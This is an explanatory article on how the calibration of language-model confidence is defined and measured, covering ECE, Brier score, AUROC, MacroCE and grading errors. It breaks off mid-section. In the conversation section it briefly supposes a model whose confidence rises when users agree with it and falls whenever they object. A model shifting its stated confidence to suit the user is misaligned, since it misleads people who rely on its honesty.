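# Calibration of confidence in question-answering models and in conversation

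## What it means for a question-answering model to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster claims to be and how often the forecaster is right. The forecaster can be a meteorologist, a doctor, or a question-answering model, which is a program, now nearly always a large language model, that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Suppose such a model answers 100 trivia questions, attaches "80% sure" to every answer, and gets 60 right. Its *confidence*, the probability it gives that an answer is correct, is 0.8. Its *accuracy*, the share of answers graded correct, is 0.6. The model is *overconfident* because its confidence exceeds its accuracy. With 95 right answers it would be *underconfident*, and with 80 it would be calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model's score would vary by chance but would usually fall between 72 and 88, so chance does not explain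 a score of 60.

The formal condition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call perfect calibration, covers every level of confidence at once:

P(correct given confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

A question-answering model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct, and 30% of those with confidence 0.3. Matching averages aren't enough, because a model could be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.5 and still have an average confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

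Calibration describes a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips point out in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), their review of the early research, that a proposition given a probability of 0.7 may prove false without discrediting the person who gave the number. But if the same person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong. A calibration figure therefore applies to a particular model on a particular collection of questions, and it can change with the collection.

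Calibration also differs from accuracy and from *discrimination*, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever the actual values. A model that gets 30 of 100 obscure questions right, with confidence 0.3 each time, is perfectly calibrated even though most of its answers are wrong. It has no discrimination, since it gives every answer the same confidence. A model that gives 0.99 to each correct answer and 0.98 to each wrong one has perfect discrimination, but it is very badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong. This is why *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports one measure of how well confidence matches accuracy and another of how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

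### From weather forecasts to language models

The practice started in weather forecasting. Lichtenstein and colleagues recount that in 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed giving every forecast a number to show how probable it was, and he checked 1,951 of his own. Those he had marked as almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the doubtful ones 78.7%. By 1967–68, the United States Weather Bureau's rain probabilities for the nearest forecast period differed from the observed frequencies by only 3 percentage points on average.

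*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the most often repeated definition of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which he forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Dawid noted that this is a weak test of skill, since a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day passes it. He also proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated on *any* long run of selected days, provided each day is selected using only what was known before its outcome.

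Ordinary people are less well calibrated than meteorologists. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, when they assign a probability of 0.9 on moderately difficult questions, they are typically right only 75% of the time. But people are sometimes underconfident. In a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, undergraduates and clinical psychologists used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. In their first session, the undergraduates were right 70% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.78, but on the easy profiles the two groups together were slightly underconfident, with 87% right at a confidence of 0.83. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence in eleven language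 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

Guo and colleagues studied calibration in modern neural networks by comparing a small image classifier of 1998 design with a 110-layer one from 2016. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. They explain that a large network soon classifies almost all its training examples correctly, after which training can still lower its loss (the penalty that training minimizes) by raising its confidence. Later networks did not all follow this pattern. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated.

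Also in 2021, Jiang, Araki and colleagues, in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether the probabilities that three language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, gave their answers matched the chance of those answers being correct. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The researchers' answer to whether these probabilities matched was "a relatively emphatic no". They tested only questions with listed options or with a passage to copy from. They left out free-form answers because a paraphrase of a correct answer is still correct, and they found such answers hard to grade.

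### What the tests look like

The range of confidence levels that make sense depends on the format of the question. In an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, someone asked whether absinthe is "a precious stone" or "a liqueur" has a 0.5 chance of being right by guessing, so a confidence below 0.5 in the chosen option makes no sense. Someone asked only "What is absinthe?" may reasonably have any confidence from 0 to 1 in their answer.

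Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run, since a program only has to compare the chosen option with the answer key. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) introduced SciQ, a widely used set of 13,700 science exam questions. Removing the options turns SciQ into a test of short free-form answers.

Two other datasets are used mainly to test short answers from memory. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, such as which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). About 93% of the answers in a sample of 200 were titles of Wikipedia articles, which makes them short and fairly easy to match. *Natural Questions* (Redfield, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) uses real Google searches. Annotators marked a long and a short answer to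 each on a Wikipedia page, where the page contained one. Both datasets came with documents because they were designed to test answering from a supplied text. Later researchers dropped the documents and gave the model only the question, a task that *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named closed-book question answering. Without the documents, the model's uncertainty is about what it has learned, rather than mostly about whether it has read a passage correctly.

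The models in these tests usually answer by sampling, which means that each next token is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Most have also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further on requests paired with good replies. This makes a model answer a question when it might otherwise just continue the text.

By 2024 TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy for leading models, and OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, report that GPT-4o answered 38% of them correctly. Question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had got it wrong. This makes the test hard, but Dawid's theorem excludes this kind of selection because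 it uses the outcome. A model can be calibrated on trivia in general and still look overconfident on questions chosen because it, or a close relative, failed them.

### How a grading error becomes a calibration error

A person or a program has to decide which answers count as correct. The simplest way is alias matching, in which a program compares the answer with a list of accepted names, so that "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" both pass. The other common way is to give a second language model the question, the reference answer and the model's answer to grade. The SimpleQA grader works this way, returning "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Wei and colleagues read 300 of its grades and disagreed with two.

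Whatever the grader gets wrong goes straight into the calibration figure. Let a be the true accuracy, m the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

If a model is perfectly calibrated at confidence 0.8, but the grader rejects 42% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.58, or about 0.46. The model then looks overconfident by 34 points, entirely because of the grader's errors.

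The 42% comes from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), in which people checked 141 answers by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B. Exact matching against the reference list had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so an accuracy of 82% appeared as 48%. Feng, Zhang and Chen then used these faulty grades to choose between the models' stated confidence and adjusted versions of it. The faulty grades favoured versions with lower confidence, and the human grades reversed the ranking. In a system that accepts only answers with confidence of at least 0.8, the versions chosen with the faulty grades would have rejected 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. The damage was much smaller on a fresh set of 255 questions, and might have been zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain,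 though its direction is clear as long as nearly all the grader's mistakes are rejections of correct answers.

A judge model helps, but if it is given only the reference answers, it can still reject correct answers missing from that list. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but human checkers found factually right. On average, judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction to overall accuracy that uses a sample of human-graded answers to account for the judge's two error rates. The judge may err more often on low-confidence answers than on high-confidence ones, in which case correcting a calibration figure would require separate error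 rates for each confidence level.

Grading mistakes also distort measures of discrimination. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that purely random mistakes pull every method's score toward chance in the same way, which doesn't change the methods' ranking, but systematic mistakes can change it. They tested one simple method that uses the least probable token in the answer as its measure of doubt. By picking a favorable grader for each dataset, they could place it among the best three methods on half of the datasets. When they averaged over several judges, it ranked in the top three on one in eight.

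Even with a perfect grader, measured calibration depends on the accuracy of the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so a model that answered everything correctly with full confidence would still appear about three percentage points overconfident.

### What calibrated confidence is for

A system that can accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong can withhold a doubtful answer, look the matter up, ask the user what they meant, or, in an example from Guo and colleagues, hand a doubtful diagnosis to a doctor. Wei and colleagues describe a scoring rule that shows why the confidence value itself matters. A correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p points. With confidence c, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)p, which is positive only if c is greater than p/(1 + p). For p = 3, the threshold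 is 0.75. The model from the opening example has a confidence of 0.8, so it answers every question. If it were calibrated, it would gain 0.2 points per question on average, but its true accuracy is 0.6, so it loses 0.6.

Someone with enough graded answers could find a better cut-off by trial, and would then need only good discrimination. A person reading a single reply has no such record and has to take "80%" at face value. Michael and colleagues base their case for calibration on this reader, who otherwise trusts wrong answers or doubts correct ones. Users find it hard to detect miscalibration unaided because it shows only over a series of answers. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) therefore asked participants to judge an AI's calibration only after a series of tasks.

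### Where the simple definition gives way

The definition assumes that each question has one right answer. SimpleQA was designed to meet this condition. It excludes "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", for example, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. Some exceptions slipped through. One question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition, and it was there in both 2014 and 2015. A model that has learned both years might give each a probability of 0.5. Either answer is right, so a confidence of 0.5 is far too low. But if the answer key lists only 2014, the grader marks half of the model's answers wrong, and 0.5 looks perfectly calibrated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes *confidence*, which attaches to a particular answer, from *uncertainty*, which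 depends on the question alone. When several answers are right, a model can spread its probability widely without being unsure of any of them.

Conversation complicates this definition, which pairs one question with one confidence. Over several turns (a turn is a user's message and the model's reply), a model's confidence in an answer may rise from 0.3 to 0.9 as the user adds clues. Both numbers can be calibrated, just as a forecaster can rightly revise tomorrow's chance of rain. It is less clear which answers to group together when measuring calibration. A model could be overconfident whenever the user agrees with it and underconfident whenever the user objects, and these errors might cancel out in a figure pooled over all turns. Dawid's theorem suggests a stricter standard, under which calibration should also hold within subsets such as the answers that follow "are you sure?", because anyone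 can select those without knowing which are correct. Such an objection may contain no information about the answer, and if confidence drops every time a user makes one, it is no longer measuring only the chance that the answer is right.

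## Measures of calibration and what each one misses

All the common measures of calibration need a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether it is correct. They differ in how they combine the two, which an example with ten answers can show. Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and three in each group are correct. Its accuracy is 0.6 and its average confidence is 0.75. It is overconfident at 0.9 and calibrated at 0.6. Because both groups are right equally often, the difference in confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

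### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins, usually about ten of equal width, and plots one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The ten answers produce one point on the diagonal, at confidence 0.6, and one point 0.3 below it, at confidence 0.9. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the average confidence of its bin. A point at the middle of the bin can mislead when the answers cluster at one end. The diagram also doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, as Guo and colleagues note, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

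*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Half of the ten answers are in bins with a gap of 0.3 and half are in bins with a gap of 0, so ECE is 0.15.

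ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. In the example it is +0.15. This difference can't replace ECE, because average confidence can match accuracy even when a model is poorly calibrated.

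If all ten answers instead have confidence 0.6, they fall into one bin with accuracy 0.6, and ECE drops to 0 even though the confidence can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, a 2026 benchmark of scientific question answering, warns that this happens with real models. If a model's confidences collapse into a narrow range that happens to lie near its accuracy, ECE can be low even though no confidence threshold is useful.

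### How the bins change the result

Expected calibration error (ECE) can depend heavily on which bins the evaluator chooses. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence, of which three are correct, and five at 0.6, of which four are correct. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into different bins. Confidence is 0.3 too high in one and 0.2 too low in the other, so ECE is 0.25. With only two bins, all ten answers fall into the upper one, where average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.7. ECE is then only 0.05, because the overconfidence in one group mostly cancels the underconfidence in the other.

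Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. A bin with a single answer has an accuracy of 0 or 1, so even a reasonable confidence of 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 or 0.6. With one answer per bin, the original ten answers have an ECE of 0.45 instead of 0.15.

*Calibrate* (2022) reports that going from only eight bins to ten greatly altered the reliability diagram of a program that classified breast tumours. Some evaluators put equal numbers of answers into each bin instead of using bins of equal width. Others use a rule to set the number of bins. The rule in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) is to add bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next.

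Chance also inflates ECE, because random deviations in either direction count as gaps. A perfectly calibrated model that gave five answers at 0.9 and five at 0.6 would have an average ECE of about 0.14. The 0.15 in the example would therefore be no evidence of miscalibration if it came from only ten answers, so the ten must represent a much larger set with the same proportions. With 1,000 answers, the contribution of chance shrinks to about 0.014. An evaluator can estimate this contribution by keeping the confidences, repeatedly drawing random outcomes as if every confidence were right, and computing ECE each time. Lane describes bootstrapping as a way to estimate the uncertainty of a measured value. The evaluator draws many new sets from the graded answers, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the measure on each.

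*Maximum calibration error* uses the same bins but keeps only the largest gap, 0.3 in the example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. A nearly empty bin can determine the result, which is why *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves the measure out. Adding one wrong answer at confidence 0.75 to the ten in the example raises maximum calibration error from 0.3 to 0.75, but ECE only to 0.20. *Root-mean-square calibration error* squares the gaps, averages them weighted by bin size and takes the square root, which gives √(0.5 × 0.3²), or 0.21, for the original ten answers. Large gaps count for more than they do in ECE, but one small bin can't determine the result by itself.

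*Smooth ECE*, introduced by Błasiok and Nakkiran, does away with bins. In the smoothed reliability diagram, which *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) also uses, the height of the curve at each confidence level is a weighted average of the outcomes. Answers with nearby confidence count most, and the weights fall off along a bell curve. The single number averages the errors in a similar way:

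smooth ECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, cᵢ) (yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here cᵢ is the confidence of answer i, yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and K is a bell curve centred on cᵢ and folded back at 0 and 1 to keep all its weight within that range. A fixed rule sets the width of the curve equal to the resulting error, so the evaluator has no parameter to choose. A tiny change in one confidence can push an answer into the next bin and make ECE jump, but it changes smooth ECE only slightly.

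The ten answers have a smooth ECE of 0.15, the same as before, and the constant 0.6 again gets 0. Smoothing removes the arbitrary bin edges, but the measure still doesn't depend on whether the confidence is informative. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that the smoothed diagrams also leave out how sharply the confidences separate the cases, which made it hard to choose between two ways of correcting an image classifier.

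### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule needs no bins because it gives each answer its own penalty. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score gives a correct answer at confidence 0.9 a penalty of 0.01 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.81. At confidence 0.6, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The average penalty for the ten answers is 0.285, and it would improve to 0.24 if all ten had confidence 0.6.

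What makes the Brier score attractive is that a forecaster can't expect to gain by reporting anything but the true chance. If an answer has a chance q of being correct and the model reports c, the expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only if c = q. Statisticians call a measure *proper* if the true probabilities get the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other probabilities score as well. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describe properness as a guarantee that a wrong model cannot, in expectation, beat the right one. ECE gives no incentive to report each answer's true chance of being correct, because reporting the overall accuracy for every answer also scores 0.

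The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The average penalty is 0.83 for the ten answers and 0.67 once they all have confidence 0.6. One wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the whole score infinite, which Lane points out is a serious problem when some of the labels are faulty. Graders of free-form answers do reject correct ones, so the Brier score, whose penalty is at most 1 per answer, is the safer choice here.

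The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of answers with the same confidence. Despite the name, lower is better. It equals the square of the root-mean-square calibration error, and in the example it is 0.045. *Resolution* is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Both groups in the example have the overall accuracy of 0.6, so resolution is 0. *Uncertainty* is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, 0.045 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.285. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 would reduce reliability to 0 and leave the other two terms unchanged.

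In an example with nonzero resolution, a model gives ten different answers, again with six correct. Five have confidence 0.8, and four of them are right. The other five have confidence 0.4, and two of them are right. Reliability is 0 because each confidence level matches its group's accuracy. Each group's accuracy differs from the overall 0.6 by 0.2, so resolution is 0.04 and the Brier score is 0.20. This model is as well calibrated as one that always reports 0.6, but it is more useful.

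The split is exact only if several answers share each confidence value. When every value is different, each answer forms its own group and the reliability term equals the whole score, as Lane notes. Models that state their confidence in round percentages avoid this problem, but confidence computed from token probabilities has to be grouped into bins first.

A single Brier score can hide large differences between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models for a percentage confidence with each answer to 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, although Claude's accuracy was 76% and Gemini's was 83%. If each model had always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence, Claude would have scored 0.182 and Gemini 0.143. Claude's actual confidences improved on that baseline by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040, so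 Gemini matched Claude's score because it answered more questions correctly. Claude also had the lower smooth ECE, 0.059 against 0.115. Their ordinary ECEs, 0.069 and 0.086, are too close to rank them. A perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

Because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) considers it unsuitable as a pure measure of either. That's right, but it is a reason to report the score's components alongside the total, which is still the best single check against confidences that merely look good.

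### Ranking and selective answering

*AUROC* measures discrimination alone. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the definition in terms of pairs is simpler. Pick a correct and a wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Here c⁺ is the confidence of the correct answer and c⁻ that of the wrong one. The original ten answers form 24 such pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in six pairs, lower in six, and equal in twelve, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. AUROC is also 0.5 if every answer gets a confidence of 0.6. The model with confidences of 0.8 and 0.4 has an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71.

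AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing a cancer model's probabilities by 100. No patient would then seem to need advanced surgery, yet AUROC would be unchanged. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies the confidence of language models before and after they reason, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score to cover both discrimination and calibration.

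*Risk-coverage curves* help an operator use the confidence ranking to decide how many questions a system should answer. The system answers the questions where its confidence is highest and withholds the rest. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. The curve shows how risk changes as coverage rises to 100%. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.4, answering only at 0.8 gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 20%, and answering everything gives a risk of 40%. For the original ten answers, the risk is 40% at both points, so withholding the less confident half doesn't reduce it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the equivalent accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the share of questions withheld.

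A risk-coverage curve depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks its answers, so a more accurate model can have the lower, better curve even if its confidence is less informative. The curve also does not test whether the confidence values match the actual share of correct answers. An operator can see that a cut-off of 0.8 gave a 20% error rate on the graded questions, but the same cut-off may give a different rate on a new kind of question.

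### MacroCE and what it measures

*Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers who relied on ECE were pursuing confidences that help nobody. The paper studied a system built on BERT, a language model from 2018, that found Wikipedia passages and copied answers from them. One objection is that ECE averages within bins, so a right answer with too little confidence and a wrong one with too much cancel out. The other, which also applies to measures without bins, is that many correct answers can outweigh confident mistakes. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports confidence 1 has a Brier score of only 0.10.

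Their proposal, macro-average calibration error or *MacroCE*, averages the errors on correct and on wrong answers separately and gives the two averages equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × [average of (1 − c) over correct answers + average of c over wrong answers]

The always-certain model gets a MacroCE of 0.5, however accurate it is. In the original example, the average error is 0.25 on the correct answers and 0.75 on the wrong ones, so MacroCE, the mean of the two, is also 0.5. It stays at 0.5 when all ten confidences are changed to 0.6.

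On Natural Questions, the set of real Google searches, the system's uncorrected ECE was 0.304. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with one fitted number, cut ECE to 0.047 but lowered MacroCE only from 0.445 to 0.425. Reporting the same confidence for every answer gave the lowest ECE, 0.020, but a MacroCE of 0.5. Si and colleagues built a method that compares the answers of five versions of the model, saved at different stages of training. It reports a confidence of 1 if enough of them agree with the final answer and 0 otherwise. This method had the best MacroCE, 0.317, but a poor ECE, 0.331.

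Twenty people, five for each way of displaying confidence, also judged whether 100 of the system's answers were correct. Their judgments were scored with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that people accepted. F1 was 0.46 with no confidence shown, 0.48 with the raw confidence, 0.54 after temperature scaling and 0.58 with the agreement method. The agreement method also scored best on MacroCE, while temperature scaling scored best on ECE.

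This is evidence that discrimination matters to users, but weaker evidence for MacroCE itself. The agreement method uses extra information about the model, so any good measure of discrimination might have favoured it. Temperature scaling also seems to have helped people more than its tiny gain in MacroCE would suggest, although differences this small between groups of five could be due to chance.

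A line of algebra shows what MacroCE measures:

MacroCE = ½ × [1 − (average confidence on correct answers − average confidence on wrong answers)]

MacroCE depends only on the difference between the average confidence on correct answers and the average confidence on wrong ones. Adding 0.1 to every confidence leaves it unchanged, as long as none goes above 1, even if calibration gets much worse. MacroCE therefore measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. This makes it closer to AUROC than to ECE, and the words "calibration error" in its name are misleading.

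Unlike AUROC, MacroCE also rewards exaggerated confidence, because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct, the expected absolute error is 0.48 if the model reports 0.6 and 0.40 if it reports 1. Si and colleagues chose absolute over squared error because squared error favours middling values, which they considered less useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. But a middling value is the right one when an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct. The table shows the consequences for four sets of ten answers, with six correct in each set.

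| Confidence of the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (three of five correct) and 0.6 (three of five correct) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 (four of five correct) and 0.4 (two of five correct) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 1 (four of five correct) and 0 (two of five correct) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

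Replacing confidences of 0.8 and 0.4 with 1 and 0 adds no information and doesn't change the ranking. The model now assigns full confidence to one wrong answer and zero confidence to two correct ones. ECE and the Brier score get worse, but MacroCE improves from 0.42 to 0.29.

MacroCE gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers, so a model gets the lowest MacroCE by reporting 1 whenever an answer's chance of being correct is above the model's overall accuracy, and 0 whenever it is below. If the model is right 35% of the time, it minimizes MacroCE by reporting 1 for an answer with a 40% chance of being correct. When the only confidences allowed are 0 and 1, minimizing MacroCE is the same as maximizing the Youden index, which medical researchers use to choose cut-offs. Van Calster and colleagues criticize that index because it implicitly sets the cut-off at the overall rate of the outcome,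 when the cut-off should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Si and colleagues themselves list as a limitation that MacroCE encourages high or low confidence even where a middling confidence would be appropriate.

### Calibration within groups of questions

Even a model with an ECE of 0 and good discrimination can mislead everyone who uses it for only one subject. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four question-answer pairs, all with confidence 0.8. The answers' true chances of being correct are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. These average 0.8, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But if the first two pairs belong to one topic and the last two to another, the model is overconfident on the first topic, where it is right 65% of the time, and underconfident on the second, where it is right 95% of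 the time.

Their stricter condition requires confidence to match accuracy within every group:

P(correct given confidence = p and group = g) = p, for every p and every g.

A rule chosen in advance assigns each question-answer pair to a group. The error for this grouping is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all combinations of confidence and group. In the example it is 0.15, although the ordinary calibration error is 0. It can never be smaller than the ordinary error, because splitting the pairs into groups can only reduce how much overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

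The rule for grouping question-answer pairs can be as simple as a list of topics. Manggala and colleagues use a small language model to turn each pair into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then repeatedly split the collection to group similar pairs. With no splits, calibration within groups is the same as ordinary calibration. More splits make the condition stricter but leave fewer answers in each group, which widens the chance gaps between confidence and accuracy that inflate ECE. A group-wise figure from a few hundred graded answers may therefore be mostly noise.

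Correcting confidence separately for each group can also change how a system ranks its answers. Correcting 0.8 to 0.65 in one topic and to 0.95 in another can change which answers the system withholds first, whereas multiplying every confidence by the same number can't. Manggala and colleagues report that their algorithms for group-wise correction improved selective answering by up to 30%.

### Stability under rewording

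A model's confidence in an answer shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the request, or on whether the answer is "ovary" or "the ovary", a requirement that doesn't arise for weather forecasts. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that the usual measures can miss a related fault, confidence that is the same for every answer to a question. The simulation generated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and set the confidence in each answer to the success rate of its question. These confidence scores still had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, because they separated easy questions from hard ones.

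Three further measures describe how confidence varies across prompts and answers. *Robustness* is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence in one answer across differently worded prompts, averaged over questions. *Stability* is calculated the same way, but across answers that mean the same thing. *Sensitivity* is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. None of the three requires knowing which answer is correct, which helps where grading is unreliable, but a judge still has to decide which answers are equivalent.

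Xia and colleagues tested five ways of obtaining confidence on nine models, all from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They kept the questions the same but reworded the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer for the question". P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, had the highest average AUROC, 0.77. But for one GPT-4o answer, P(True) ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 depending on the wording. Stated confidence, the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 for the same answer.

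These scores depend on how widely the confidences spread. Rescaling answer probabilities with two fitted numbers raised average robustness from 0.92 to 0.98 and cut sensitivity from 0.19 to 0.05, below the 0.09 that random numbers scored. Much of this change probably comes from squeezing the values into a narrower range, which shrinks every difference between them. A constant confidence would be perfectly robust. Sensitivity also ignores direction, so a model can score well by giving the wrong answer more confidence than the right one. The three measures can expose a fault that ECE and AUROC miss, but a high score on any of the three doesn't show that the confidence is good.

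### Which measure to use

Developers seldom publish any of these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. Anyone who relies on a model's confidence will usually have to measure its calibration themselves, and the right measure depends on what the confidence is used for.

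When readers have to take a stated confidence such as "80%" at face value, the best measure is smooth ECE, or ECE with its bins stated, preferably reported with a reliability diagram and separately for each kind of question those readers ask. ECE@T and InfoECE adapt ECE to conversations. If a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold based on how harmful mistakes are, its confidence needs to be accurate near that threshold. An average over all confidence levels can hide an error there, so the part of the reliability diagram around the threshold is more informative than the overall score.

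An operator with graded answers who can set the confidence cut-off by trial needs a risk-coverage curve, and can use AUROC as a summary that doesn't depend on the cut-off. The Brier score is the best single number for choosing between two sets of confidences for the same answers, because exaggerating confidence doesn't improve the expected score. When the models differ in accuracy, it is fairer to compare how far each model's Brier score falls below the score it would get by always giving its own accuracy as its confidence. If users will phrase their requests in many ways, the evaluator should also reword the prompts and check whether the confidence changes when the answer stays the same.

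## How a confidence value is obtained from a model

A confidence value for a language model's answer has to be derived from the model's token probabilities or from other information about the model. Different methods can give very different values for the same answer.

Suppose a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" has five possible replies, with the invented probabilities below. Each word counts as one token. The first token is "It" with probability 0.3. After that, the second is always "is", and the third is "Canberra" with probability 0.8 or "Sydney" with probability 0.2.

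| Reply | Sequence probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| It is Canberra | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Sydney | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| It is Sydney | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.05 |

### Sequence probability

*Sequence probability* is the product of the probabilities of a reply's tokens:

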